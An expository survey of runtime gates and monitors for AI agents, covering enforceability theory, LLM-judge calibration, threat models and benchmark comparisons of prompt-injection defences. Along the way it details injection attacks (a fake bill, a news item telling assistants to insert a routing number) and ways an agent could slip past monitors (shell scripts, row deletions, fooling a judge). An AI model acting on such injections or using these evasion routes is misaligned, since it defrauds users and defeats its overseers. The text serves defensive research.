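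Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program's actions and stop the program. When a program breaks a liveness rule, at every point in its run it could still have gone on to comply, so the monitor never has grounds to stop it. A monitor that stops it anyway will also stop programs that were about to comply.

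Basin (2012) summarizes the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions must be enough to tell whether the program complied, and nothing bad may happen on any prefix of a compliant trace. The customer-table invariants and the transition rule that closed rows never change meet both conditions.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety property. If every refund needs a receipt within 24 hours, a missing receipt is a definite violation once the 24 hours are up. But the gate still can't enforce the rule, because it can't stop time or write the receipt. It can only detect the missing receipt and alert someone. Basin's refinement of Schneider's theory separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

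### A theory of gates for agents

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to agents that call tools. The running example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money for a user, under three rules:

- Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user has revoked the assistant's access.

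The revocation rule needs one bit of memory, which the gate sets when the user revokes access. For the cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient each day. If the cap is $500 and Bob has received $450 today, the gate refuses another $100 for Bob but allows $50, and it allows $100 for Carol. The date has to come from a clock the agent can't influence, or the agent could label today's transfer with tomorrow's date.

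Ray requires a gate to be both sound and transparent. A sound gate lets no violation through, however hostile the sequence of proposals. A transparent gate never blocks or changes anything in a sequence that complies with the rule. Requiring both rules out a gate that is sound only because it refuses everything, or transparent only because it allows everything.

The main theorem states when a gate can be both. For any rule P that permits at least one trace,

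a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

Good(P) is the set of finite traces that don't contain a bad prefix. RA[T; Π] describes a gate with a finite number of control states, registers for values such as a user's identity, and counters for each recipient. T is the set of comparisons the gate may make on the registers and counters, and Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts it can look up. In words, a gate can enforce a rule exactly when every violation shows at some finite point in the trace and the gate has the memory and the facts to recognize that point.

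One direction of the proof constructs a gate that follows the trace and refuses exactly those operations that would complete a bad prefix. The gate therefore blocks every violation and never refuses an operation in a compliant sequence.

The other direction is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a gate enforces a rule that isn't a safety property. Then some forbidden trace x₁, x₂, x₃, … has no bad prefix, so for every n its first n operations are also the start of a permitted trace. Suppose an agent proposes x₁, x₂, x₃, … in order. When the agent proposes xₙ, the gate has the same information as it would in a permitted trace that starts with the same n operations. Transparency requires the gate to allow xₙ in the permitted trace, so it also allows xₙ in the forbidden one. This holds for every n, so the gate allows the whole forbidden trace and isn't sound. Ray shows that the argument also holds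 for a gate that decides partly at random.

A sound and transparent gate leaves a finite sequence unchanged exactly when that sequence is a good prefix. The gate is therefore already a machine that recognizes good prefixes, and the memory condition follows from this.

### Why a gate can't ensure that every payment is confirmed

Consider the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't tell which of these sequences it is in:

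| Sequence | Does it comply? | What the gate must do with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then confirm | Yes | Allow it, to be transparent |
| Pay, then never confirm | No | Block it, to be sound |

The two sequences are identical up to the payment, so no gate can handle both correctly. Once the money has gone, the gate cannot get it back.

An older kind of monitor, the edit automaton, can enforce this rule by holding actions back and releasing them later. It keeps the payment in a buffer until the agent proposes the confirmation, then sends both. If the agent never proposes the confirmation, the monitor never sends the payment. Ray's gate can't do this because transparency applies at every step, so even a delay counts as interference with a compliant sequence.

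That standard is strict, and many companies would accept a short delay. The systems that hold back irreversible effects until a transaction commits already work much like an edit automaton. But buffering a payment works only if the agent can produce the confirmation without the payment's result. If "confirm" means that the recipient acknowledges the money, the payment will never go out, because the recipient can't acknowledge money that is still being held back.

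An expert can often replace such a rule with a stricter safety property. A runtime check can enforce "never pay until the user has confirmed the amount and recipient" or "never start a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". Under the second rule, at most one payment can stay unconfirmed forever.

### Can a tool tell whether a rule set ever refuses anything?

A set of rules that can never refuse an operation probably contains a mistake, so an engineer would like to catch this before deployment. The compiler in *The Missing Layer* is meant to run a related test for clauses that can never apply.

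Ray proves that if a rule language is expressive enough, no tool can always answer this question. The language needs only two counters that its rules can raise, lower and test for zero. Marvin Minsky's two-counter machines have just these operations, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine will halt.

The proof turns any such machine into a rule set. The gate's counters are the machine's counters, and each "tick" operation the agent proposes advances the machine by one step. The gate refuses the tick on which the machine would halt. The rule set therefore refuses a tick if and only if the machine halts, so a tool that could always answer the engineer's question would also solve the halting problem. The gate can still enforce these rules easily, because it only has to compute one step at a time and, unlike the tool, doesn't have to predict every possible session.

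The question becomes decidable if the rule language is more restricted:

- Counters can go up but never down.
- A test compares one counter, with or without the proposed amount added, to a fixed number. It never compares two counters.
- An operation that names a recipient reads and changes only that recipient's counters.
- Separate rules don't read each other's memory.

These restrictions let a tool check a finite number of cases instead of an infinite number. If the cap is $500 per recipient, in whole dollars, totals of $501 and $9,000 have the same consequences, because both are over the cap and neither can come back down. The tool therefore needs to distinguish only 502 values (0 to 500, and "more than 500"). It also needs to track only one recipient at a time, because if a session with a thousand recipients breaks the cap, the transfers to one of them would break it on their own.

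Ray shows that the problem for this class is in PSPACE, so the memory a tool needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rule set. The running time can still be exponential in the worst case. The class includes the cap, the revocation rule, authentication before access, and various quotas.

The class leaves out some ordinary rules. The final refund rule compares the total paid on an order with the total a manager has approved, and neither is a fixed number. A budget that releases a reservation when a payment fails needs a counter that goes down. A rule set outside the class can still be decidable. For example, a single budget that stays between 0 and 1,000 has a finite number of values, so a tool could check all of them. A sensible rule language would accept both kinds of rule and warn the author when it can no longer guarantee an answer.

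### When a fallible judge replaces an exact test

The theorem assumes that the facts in Π are correct. That is reasonable for "is this address on the approved list?" but not for "does this email contain personal data?" For semantic questions like the second, a gate usually uses a judge, a language model that reads the proposed operation and returns a risk score. The gate blocks the operation if the score reaches a threshold θ.

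The judge can make two kinds of error. The miss rate β is the share of violating operations that the gate allows, and the false-refusal rate α is the share of legitimate operations that it blocks. Lowering θ reduces misses but increases false refusals. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that, for a given miss rate, the information available to the judge sets a minimum false-refusal rate.

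Telling a judge where an instruction came from can help it recognize unauthorized tool calls. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of calls from AgentDojo, a public test environment in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The call and the text were the same within each pair, but in one case the instruction came from the user, which made the call authorized, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which didn't. A judge that receives only the call can do no better than 50% at telling which one is unauthorized. When given the source, a judge with about 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorized call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 56.1%, so supplying the information doesn't ensure that the model uses it.

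Errors also accumulate over a session. If an agent proposes H violating operations and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

If a judge has a 2% miss rate and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 violating steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To keep that chance below 5%, the judge could miss no more than about 0.26% of violations.

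This calculation assumes that every step is a violation and that the judge's errors are independent. If each step has only a 10% chance of being a violation, the risk over 20 steps drops to about 4%. A judge that always gives the same answer to the same email will either catch all 20 copies or miss all 20, so the risk stays at 2%. An agent that rewords the email after each refusal gets something closer to 20 independent attempts. The risk can't exceed 20 × 2% = 40%, however the errors depend on each other.

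False refusals accumulate in the same way. If checks wrongly block 10% of legitimate steps, an agent that takes 20 such steps has about an 88% chance of being blocked at least once, again assuming independent errors.

A second judge reduces missed violations only if it catches some that the first judge misses, and it can also increase false refusals. Suppose each judge misses 2% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate operations, and the gate refuses an operation if either judge flags it. If their errors are independent, the miss rate falls to 0.04% and false refusals rise to 19%. But the miss rate stays at 2% if both judges miss the same violations, which may well happen when the two models learned from similar text.

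### Calibrating the threshold

A company can choose θ by calibration. It collects examples of violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control. For n violating examples, a target risk δ and a session of H steps, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the n scores, where

k = ⌊(n + 1)δ / H⌋,

and the brackets mean rounding down. If k is 0, the examples are too few to support the target, and the gate refuses everything.

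If future violations resemble the examples, this procedure keeps the average probability of an unsafe session at or below δ, however good or bad the judge is. The average is over many possible sets of examples, so the probability under one company's threshold may be higher than δ. With a poor judge, meeting the target means refusing more legitimate work. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker deliberately produces violations unlike the examples.

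Ray tried the method with 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, each treated as a single step (H = 1). Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Each of the 500 trials split the data differently, using half to set the threshold and the other half to test it.

With a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything because there were too few examples. Half of the 35 violations is at most 18, and the formula then gives (18 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to 0, so even a nearly perfect judge would have blocked everything.

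With a target miss rate of 10%, k is 1, so the lowest-scoring violation in the sample sets the threshold. For Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the gate then missed about 1% of violations and refused 78% of legitimate instructions. Loosening the target to 20% raised the miss rate to 13.8%, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so the data couldn't confirm that the gate met even this target.

The 23 judges and four targets made 92 combinations. In 24, the gate blocked everything. In another 42, the measured miss rate met the target but the upper confidence bound didn't. Only the remaining 26 met the target with some statistical confidence.

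Judges could probably do better than these numbers, because they were given bare instructions without the conversation or the tool outputs. An attacker's goal can look like an ordinary request when nothing shows where it came from. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% of violations and refused only 3% of legitimate calls at the 10% target. That set is also small, and it includes some fairly obvious violations, such as destructive commands.

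Models labelled as safety products can have the same problem. Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of the violations in the set of 60 calls and 46% of those from AgentDojo, with a false refusal rate of about 10% on both. Meta trained it to recognize harmful text, which a transfer to the wrong account may not contain.

Longer sessions need far more examples. For a 5% risk over 20 steps, the formula's threshold refuses everything if there are fewer than 399 violating examples. A company can avoid dividing by H if it calibrates on whole sessions instead of single steps, but then it needs complete sessions that resemble its future ones. Few companies will have hundreds of recorded violations of a new rule, and examples they write themselves may not resemble real ones.

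Past sessions also can't show how an agent will respond to being refused. Ray constructs two systems with the same judge and identical behaviour when no gate is present. After a refusal, the agent in one system stops proposing violations, while the agent in the other may propose a new one. The gate in the second system has to intervene more often, but a company can't tell which system it has from recordings made without a gate. The same limit applies to NOMOS's replay test, which counts refusals in old sessions.

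Where possible, an expert should replace a semantic question with an exact one. For example, the rule "The user must approve every email to a recipient who is not on the approved list" can be checked without a judge. This rule interrupts some harmless emails, but a gate that refuses 78% of harmless emails is hardly less disruptive. The exact rule also misses no harmful emails, as long as the list is right and the user reads what she approves.

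### Patient isolation and other rules about information

The clinical specification in *The Missing Layer* includes an invariant called patient isolation: information about one patient must never appear in queries from a clinician's session about another patient. According to the specification, this is guaranteed even when the free text in a patient's chart contains instructions to the agent.

Suppose the agent reads Ms Adams's chart, which records that she has HIV. Later, in a session about Mr Bell, it asks a drug database how an antibiotic interacts with HIV medication. The query doesn't name Ms Adams, but it may leak information from her chart. Alternatively, Mr Bell may have mentioned HIV himself, or the agent may be checking a standard list of interactions.

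To settle this, one would have to compare two runs that are the same except for Ms Adams's chart. If the query in Mr Bell's session changes when her diagnosis changes, information has flowed from her chart to his session. If it stays the same, it hasn't. The requirement is

for all runs r and r′ that differ only in Adams's data: queries(r, Bell) = queries(r′, Bell).

This is a condition on pairs of runs, so it fails the requirement that compliance be judged from a single sequence of actions. Schneider excludes information-flow policies from what a monitor can enforce for this reason. The comparison is harder with a language model because two runs can differ by chance even when the charts are identical, so one would have to compare how often each query occurs.

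A gate can only approximate the rule, so it will allow some queries that break the rule or block some that don't. It could search each query for other patients' names, record numbers and diagnoses. This would miss paraphrases, and it would block legitimate queries that mention a diagnosis the patient shares with someone else. A refusal could also leak information about another patient, because the clinician would learn that the query matched that patient's chart.

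The stricter approximation limits access. A session about Mr Bell starts with an empty memory and may read only his records. Reading a forbidden record is a single event in a single trace, so this rule is a safety property and a gate can enforce it exactly. An agent that never receives Ms Adams's data can't reveal it. But the rule also forbids useful reading, for example when a doctor treating a newborn needs the mother's chart.

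Sterling proves a property of this two-run kind for the ontology-based system. If two states of the whole system differ only in data that an agent may not read, the agent makes the same proposal in both, given the same responses from its language model and tools. No runtime check could have established this. The proof relies on the system's design, in which an agent's proposal depends only on its own slice of the data and those responses. The property also depends on the tools, since a search tool that reads other patients' records would give the agent their data. Sterling leaves it to the surrounding software to prevent that.

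### When refusing is not safe

In Ray's model, a refused operation becomes a "no-op", an action with no external effect. Refusing can then never cause a violation, so a gate that is unsure can always refuse. This is realistic for the email assistant, because an unsent email harms nobody's privacy.

For other systems, doing nothing also has consequences. If the gate refuses the second half of a customer's change of address, the database can undo the first half, but an agent that has stopped one medicine and is about to order its replacement can't undo the first step in the same way. The clinical specification blocks any recommendation that conflicts with a patient's allergies and sends it to a high-priority queue for review. That is fairly safe because a clinician is present and can choose a dose without the agent, but it would be much less safe if the agent controlled the pump.

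Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, use shields for systems that keep moving. A shield checks each action a learned controller proposes and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. It uses a model of the environment to predict what each action would lead to. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A check that first blocks acceleration when an obstacle is 30 metres away acts too late, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

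The shield therefore works with a set of states, W, that is smaller than the set the invariant allows. W is the largest set in which every state satisfies the invariant and has at least one action that keeps the system in W, whatever the environment does next. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in W, so if the system starts in W, a safe action is always available.

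Computing W requires a model of everything the environment might do. Ray points out that shields assume a finite model and an exact test for unsafe states, while an agent's operations contain unlimited kinds of data and some of its rules depend on a fallible judge. Nobody can model how a customer will react to an email as well as they can model a car's braking distance. For most agents, the practical substitute for computing W is to ask the expert, for every rule, what should happen after a refusal and who has to act if the agent isn't allowed to.

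### What a proof of preserved invariants covers

Sterling's main theorem is that the ontology-based system never reaches a state that breaks one of its invariants. Only a central program can change the shared data. Agents send it proposals, which it handles one at a time. For each proposal, it computes the state that would result, tests every invariant on that state, and makes the change only if all of them hold.

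The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. The initial state satisfies the invariants by assumption. Each later step either leaves the data unchanged or moves to a state that has passed every test, so every reachable state satisfies them too. The proof requires no assumptions about the agents. It covers hallucinated proposals, injected instructions and faulty code for applying a change, because the program tests the resulting state and not the agent's description of it.

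Sterling reports that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix of formal proofs, and that earlier versions had errors. The central induction is short enough to check by hand. But it applies to a mathematical model, and Sterling recommends a separate layer of monitoring in case the actual software has bugs.

The assumption about the initial state matters in practice because the program tests every invariant in full. If the customer table contained one old error, the program would reject every change until a single proposal repaired the table. The shortened database tests avoid this problem.

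The theorem also concerns recorded data. In the system for disclosing security flaws, a rule can hold back publication until the software's maintainer has released a patch. If the record wrongly shows a patch as released, the system can publish the details early without violating any invariant. The proof doesn't cover the separate software that must record outside events correctly.

Each invariant in the model reads only one state, so it can't directly express the transition rule that closed rows never change. An engineer could keep a second copy of the closed rows and require the two copies to match, but faulty update code could alter both at once and still pass the check.

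The theorem holds whether or not the invariants are the right ones, which is for the expert to judge. It holds for an empty list of invariants, under which the program would accept every proposal. It also holds for the three customer table invariants, under which the system would log the change from Leeds to Paris in a closed row as approved.

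## Making the check hold against a hostile agent or hostile input

A careful data engineer would have little reason to change "Leeds" to "Paris" in a closed row, so a company might accept a gate that allows it. But an attacker who can steer the agent will choose whichever permitted operations do the most damage. Whether the rules are strong enough therefore depends on who might try to get round them and what that person can do, which a threat model sets out.

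### What a threat model has to state

The threat models in *The Missing Layer* are only a few lines long. The travel agent's assumes that an adversary may hide instructions in search results to change the booking, and requires the budget and confirmation rules to hold anyway. It leaves open whether the adversary can also change the user's budget or imitate the user's confirmation. A gate that checks the booking total against a budget of 1,000 does not enforce that limit if the agent can first raise the budget to 10,000.

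A usable threat model covers at least the four kinds of control in this table, which uses the refund agent as its example.

| What the adversary may control | Example | What follows for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposals | The agent proposes any refund, in any order, as often as it likes | The rule must hold for every sequence of calls |
| The content the agent reads | A customer's email contains instructions to the agent | The gate can't take facts from the email |
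| The arguments of a call | The agent enters a manager's name as the approver | The gate has to look up the approval itself |
| The facts the gate consults | The agent can write to the table of approvals | The rule gives no protection until the agent loses that access |

The threat model must also list what the adversary cannot control. If the adversary could control everything, including the gate, no rule would be enforceable.

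Zhang (2026) gives a much fuller threat model for *Agent libOS*, a runtime for agents that can write their own tools. Attackers may control the model's output, the files and web pages it reads, the results of its tools, the code it writes, and even free-text answers from people. They may know the names of tools and files, so keeping those names secret is no defence, and they may combine several actions that each look reasonable. Zhang trusts the runtime, the person who grants an approval, the Python interpreter, the storage system, the operating system, and any administrator who can edit the runtime's database directly, since that administrator could alter the evidence. Zhang doesn't claim to stop a hostile document from changing the model's plan, or a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

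The agent belongs in the threat model even if its developer is honest. Li and colleagues cite prompt injections that extracted company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce's Agentforce, and an autonomous agent that went out of control in a researcher's inbox.

### An agent with a shell

Anderson requires a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to verify. This is fairly easy to achieve if the agent has eight tools whose calls all pass through one function, but much harder if one of the tools is a shell, which runs any command the agent types.

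**Always invoked.** Suppose the warehouse agent asks to run `python load.py`. A gate that checks only this command can't determine whether the script loads customers through the approved tool or opens its own database connection and writes arbitrary data. *Kairos* (2026) points out that, in general, a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls can check only the actions that the agent declares. *Kairos* instead isolates the agent and puts the monitor on the agent's only channel to the outside.

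*Tether* (2026) monitors what a command does by recording its system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program) and routing its network traffic through a local proxy. It infers simpler actions from these records, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", which rules can refer to. *AgentBouncer* (2026) also checks system calls. It handles the common ones with a prepared profile and uses a language model to judge the rest, storing the model's verdicts for the remainder of the run. The model can extend an approval from one file to everything in the folder that contains it, which saves time but makes a mistaken approval more harmful.

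An agent has fewer ways around a gate at this level, but the gate has less information about what an operation means. To the operating system, C-1042's move to York is a series of bytes sent over a network connection, so a gate there can block the connection but could not easily count the customer's current rows. The database can count them, and every write to the table goes through it, whether from a tool or a script. For the customer table, it is probably best to run the checks in the database and use the lower-level gate to keep the agent away from everything else.

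Zhang similarly concludes that, for agents in general, the check should be in the code that touches the resource, because a program can bypass a check in a wrapper by calling that code directly.

Even when checks run inside the database, an engineer can overlook a way to change the data. In PostgreSQL, a check that runs when someone deletes a row doesn't run when the TRUNCATE command empties the whole table, so TRUNCATE needs its own check.

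A tamper-proof gate needs a separate user account, and preferably a separate machine, because an agent whose shell runs under the same account as the gate can edit the rule file or stop the gate. The specification needs the same protection. A coding agent with permission to merge changes into the repository that holds the rules could approve a weaker rule, which the gate would then enforce.

The check must be **small enough to verify**, and *Agenra* (2026) comes closest to this. By default, a compiled core written in Lean checks the calls, and its functions come with proofs, although users still have to trust the compiler and the runtime. Most other designs require users to trust far more code, including an SMT solver in VIGIL and an operating system in Zhang's design. A gate that consults a language model is even further from meeting the requirement, because nobody knows how to verify a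 model with billions of parameters. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) adds that a model used as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls.

### What the customer-table rules leave open

In Kumar and Jha's threat model for the customer table, the adversary may issue arbitrary writes. The following analysis takes that literally. The analysis and the extra rules are not theirs.

The rule about current rows applies to every customer key, but the specification doesn't define where the list of keys comes from. Suppose the gate reads it from the table itself. For a table D, the list is then

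keys(D) = {k : D contains a row for customer k}.

Now the agent deletes both of C-1042's rows. This removes C-1042 from the list, so the gate no longer counts its current rows. The other two invariants apply to rows and pairs of versions, and C-1042 has none left that could violate them, so the deletion passes. The agent could even delete every customer, because an empty table satisfies all three invariants.

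The gate could take the list from the company's sales system instead. C-1042 would then have zero current rows, and the gate would block the deletion, provided the agent can't also write to the sales system. But the gate would still allow the agent to delete only the closed Leeds row, because the remaining York row would give C-1042 exactly one current row, with valid dates and no gap. Last year's sales would then lose their address.

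An invariant can't catch this, because the table that results is one that a customer who had always lived in York might have. The gate has to compare the table before the transaction, D, with the table at the commit, D′. In ordinary loading, an existing row either stays as it is or, if it is the current row, closes. This gives two transition rules:

- **Closed rows stay.** If D contains a row r that isn't current, D′ contains r with every value unchanged.
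- **Current rows can only close.** If D contains a current row r, D′ contains either r itself or a closed copy of r, which differs only in effective_to and is_current.

The rule for closed rows blocks the change from Leeds to Paris and the deletion of the Leeds row. The rule for current rows stops the agent from overwriting York with Paris in place, which would also pass the three invariants. Together they ensure that every row in D leaves a row in D′ with the same customer key, so

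keys(D) ⊆ keys(D′).

No customer can disappear, even though the gate still reads its list from a table the adversary can write to. The two rules also block a less obvious falsification, in which the agent moves both the end of the Leeds row and the start of the York row to 1 May 2025. This would keep the history continuous but assign six weeks of sales to the wrong city.

Both rules protect only existing rows. An agent could still falsify a customer's history by inserting a closed London row that ends on the day the Leeds row begins. To prevent this, a third rule could require any new row for an existing customer to start later than that customer's current row in D.

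These tests take little compute, since the database only compares the old and new versions of the rows that a transaction touches. But they also block legitimate changes, such as correcting a misspelling of "Leeds" or erasing a customer's data when she has a legal right to have it erased. The company needs a separate procedure for such cases, with a person's approval and permissions that the agent doesn't have.

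One attack still satisfies every rule. The agent closes the York row and opens a Paris row with today's date, for a customer who hasn't moved. This change has the same form as a real move, so comparing D with D′ can't expose it. The gate needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an address change in the sales system, and the adversary must not be able to forge that evidence.

### Which facts a gate may trust

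NOMOS accepts facts only from fields in the results that tools return and from the user's own messages, not from anything the agent asserts. If an injected document leads the agent to state that the user has approved a transfer, the gate still blocks the transfer because the user's messages contain no approval.

An approval also covers only one attempt. In a run that Yu and colleagues describe, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently retried. The gate blocked the retry, and the agent handed the customer to a human. This inconveniences the customer, but without the restriction an agent could keep changing the booking after each failure until it no longer matched what she had approved.

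A tool result is only as reliable as the process that writes the underlying record. The NOMOS banking rule allows payments to anyone who already appears in the account's transaction history. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could send the user a small unsolicited payment to appear in the history, and then receive money. Their tests didn't include this attack, because AgentDojo's attackers can edit text in existing records but can't create new ones. An expert could guard against this attack by counting only people the user has paid before, or by requiring confirmation. In a similar example from *Agenra*, a compromised directory returns the wrong address, and the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up addresses.

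Software can also misread a trustworthy source. NOMOS treats a file as named by the user if the file's identifier appears in her request. In two test runs, the request contained a numbered list, and the gate mistook the list numbers 1 and 2 for file identifiers and allowed the agent to delete those files on an attacker's instructions.

VIGIL depends on a different assumption, that its collector records everything relevant. The archive script that hid a deletion from the trace broke this assumption by accident, but an attacker could easily break it on purpose. In Li and colleagues' threat model, the adversary can control the contents of a skill, including its scripts, and so could put the forbidden step inside a script, where VIGIL's collector won't record it. Running scripts under a system-call monitor such as *Tether* would narrow this gap.

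### Rules about where a value came from

A value's provenance is the record of where it came from, such as the user's message or a web page. A provenance rule allows or refuses an operation based on that record, so the gate doesn't have to recognize an attack by its wording.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a very simple version. The monitor keeps a set of tools the agent may use, and removes some once the agent has read untrusted text. For instance, an agent that has opened a web page might lose its email tool for the rest of the session. The monitor can enforce this exactly, however persuasive the page is. But the agent then can't do any job that requires reading a page and emailing someone about it.

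Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues' CaMeL (2025) tracks individual values instead. It derives the steps of the task from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data, so this data can't add steps. As the program runs, each value carries a record of its sources and of who may receive it, and values computed from it inherit that record. CaMeL checks these records before each tool call. For example, if the user asks the agent to email a report to an address in the meeting notes, a rule can treat that address differently from one the user typed.

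In Yu and colleagues' summary of CaMeL's results, successful attacks fell to zero for some models. Overall task success fell by 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. In the headline configuration, it was 77% with the defence and 84% without it.

Zhang's labels separate sensitivity, which determines who may receive a piece of data, from integrity, which describes how far the system may rely on it. A clinic may be allowed to send a patient's chart to a specialist, but that permission doesn't make the specialist's address reliable if the agent found it in an unverified email. Zhang therefore tests integrity separately, and permission to release data can't raise it.

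This tracking becomes less precise when a language model combines its inputs. If a model reads the user's request, a chart and a web page and then writes a sentence, no program can reliably tell which input produced which word. A cautious system gives the sentence the lowest integrity of anything the model has read, and soon has to treat nearly everything the agent writes as untrusted. *Kairos* concludes that gates in general have this problem. Whether an effect is authorized often depends on provenance that the monitor can only approximate, so a gate that must either allow or block an effect will block some legitimate work or allow some attacks.

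### A comparison on banking tasks

Yu and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks. An agent running on a small open model, gemma-4-26B, handled 16 ordinary requests, such as paying a bill. The attackers had nine goals, including sending themselves money and changing the user's password. The researchers ran each request twice with each goal, for 288 attack runs, and three times without an attack.

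| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text in the prompt | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools the task seems not to need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
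| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Marking text and repeating the request only change what the model reads, so they don't stop the model from acting on an injection that persuades it. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues) and NOMOS both check every call with fixed rules outside the model. They differ mainly in where the rules come from. A language model writes Progent's policy from each user's request in the version tested here, whereas NOMOS compiles a written policy once and applies it to every request.

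That difference explains the 16 attacks that Progent let through. Twelve came from two requests to pay a bill, one of them "like last month". The other four came from refund requests in which the recipient was in the transaction history. None of the requests contained the recipient's account number, so a policy based on the request had nothing to compare the recipient with and allowed the attacker's account number.

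In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a particular file. The attacker has replaced the bill with a message, apparently from the user, that asks for a payment to another account first. The agent calls the payment tool, but NOMOS blocks the call because the user never named that account and it doesn't appear in the transaction history. But the genuine bill's account number also appears only in the file, so when there is no attack, NOMOS blocks the payment the user wants.

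With only 16 tasks, NOMOS's effect on ordinary task success is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. Its advantage over Progent on ordinary tasks isn't statistically significant. Yu and colleagues also built NOMOS and ran both systems themselves. They could test only Progent's automatic policies, because its public code includes no hand-written ones. Progent's developers report better results in their own tests, where 1.0% of attacks succeeded with automatic policies and none with hand-written ones.

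The zero for NOMOS means no attacker reached a goal as AgentDojo defines it. In 8 of the 288 runs, the agent still made a payment because of an injection, but sent it to someone already in the transaction history, so the benchmark didn't count it. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and cost the user $41,250. Most of that was four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. NOMOS has a rule that the user must have requested any change, but the check for that rule treats every payment to a known payee as requested. A stronger rule would require a request for each specific payment, which Yu and colleagues haven't tried.

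The cost of provenance rules also varied widely across AgentDojo's four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without and with NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office documents and email | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

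Yu and colleagues attribute the spread to how often legitimate work involves names and links that the agent finds by reading. A customer usually knows whom she wants to pay, but someone in a workplace chat might ask the agent to summarize an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The gate cannot distinguish a link in a colleague's message from one in an attacker's, so a rule that allows only what the user named blocks both.

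Provenance rules also miss attacks that use a permitted recipient. In one travel run with Llama, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named for another purpose. The gate also can't stop attacks that need no tool call. In four of the five successful travel attacks on the gemma agent, the goal was only to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its answer.

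### Would a two-line rule have stopped the news injection?

The news-injection case in *The Missing Layer* is also an attack through text. The financial firm's assistant drafts client briefings from the firm's records, market data and a news service. An attacker publishes a news item that is accurate except for a paragraph instructing AI assistants to add a recommendation that the client wire money to a certain routing number. The assistant complies, the manager sends the draft with minor edits, and the money is gone before the daily compliance review.

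Kumar and Jha's two-line rule would let a briefing summarize the news but not make a recommendation based on it. Every briefing is supposed to draw on the news, so the provenance half of the rule would label every draft as partly derived from it, whether or not the news item contained an attack. The decision then depends entirely on the semantic half, which checks whether the draft recommends an action.

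That question is hard to answer consistently. A faithful summary might report that analysts advise selling a stock, or that bondholders must respond to an offer by 30 June, and a judge that blocked such statements would make the briefings much less useful. An attacker could avoid the language of recommendation and write, "Settlement for existing holders is through the following account," which a judge that looked only for advice might allow. A judge might well have caught an injection as crude as this one, but it couldn't guarantee the result.

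An exact rule, such as "No draft may contain a bank account or routing number that isn't in the firm's own records," could stop the described attack with more certainty. A program can find such numbers and look them up. NOMOS already has a comparable predicate for chat messages, which detects web addresses that the user never named. The attacker could respond by spelling out the digits or giving a telephone number, so the firm would need further rules, and even those wouldn't cover every harmful recommendation. But the rule's scope is clear, so people are unlikely to mistake it for a general defence against bad advice.

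### When the attacker can influence the judge

Any judge the firm used would have to read the draft, including the part the attacker wrote. The calibration described earlier assumes that future violations resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Ray calculates how much of the guarantee still holds when an attacker can alter what the judge reads.

Suppose an attacker can change at most ρ tokens (words or pieces of words) of the judge's input, while the operation itself stays the same. Let η̄(ρ) be the most that such changes can raise the probability of missing a violation, at any threshold. If the company calibrated for a risk of δ over H steps, then

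probability of an unsafe session ≤ min{1, δ + H · η̄(ρ)}.

The bound multiplies any increase in the miss rate by H, the number of steps, so even small weaknesses matter. For a target of 5% over 20 steps, an attacker who raises the miss rate by one percentage point raises the bound to 5% + 20 × 1% = 25%. With a five-point increase, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The actual risk may be lower than the bound, but the company can no longer promise that it is.

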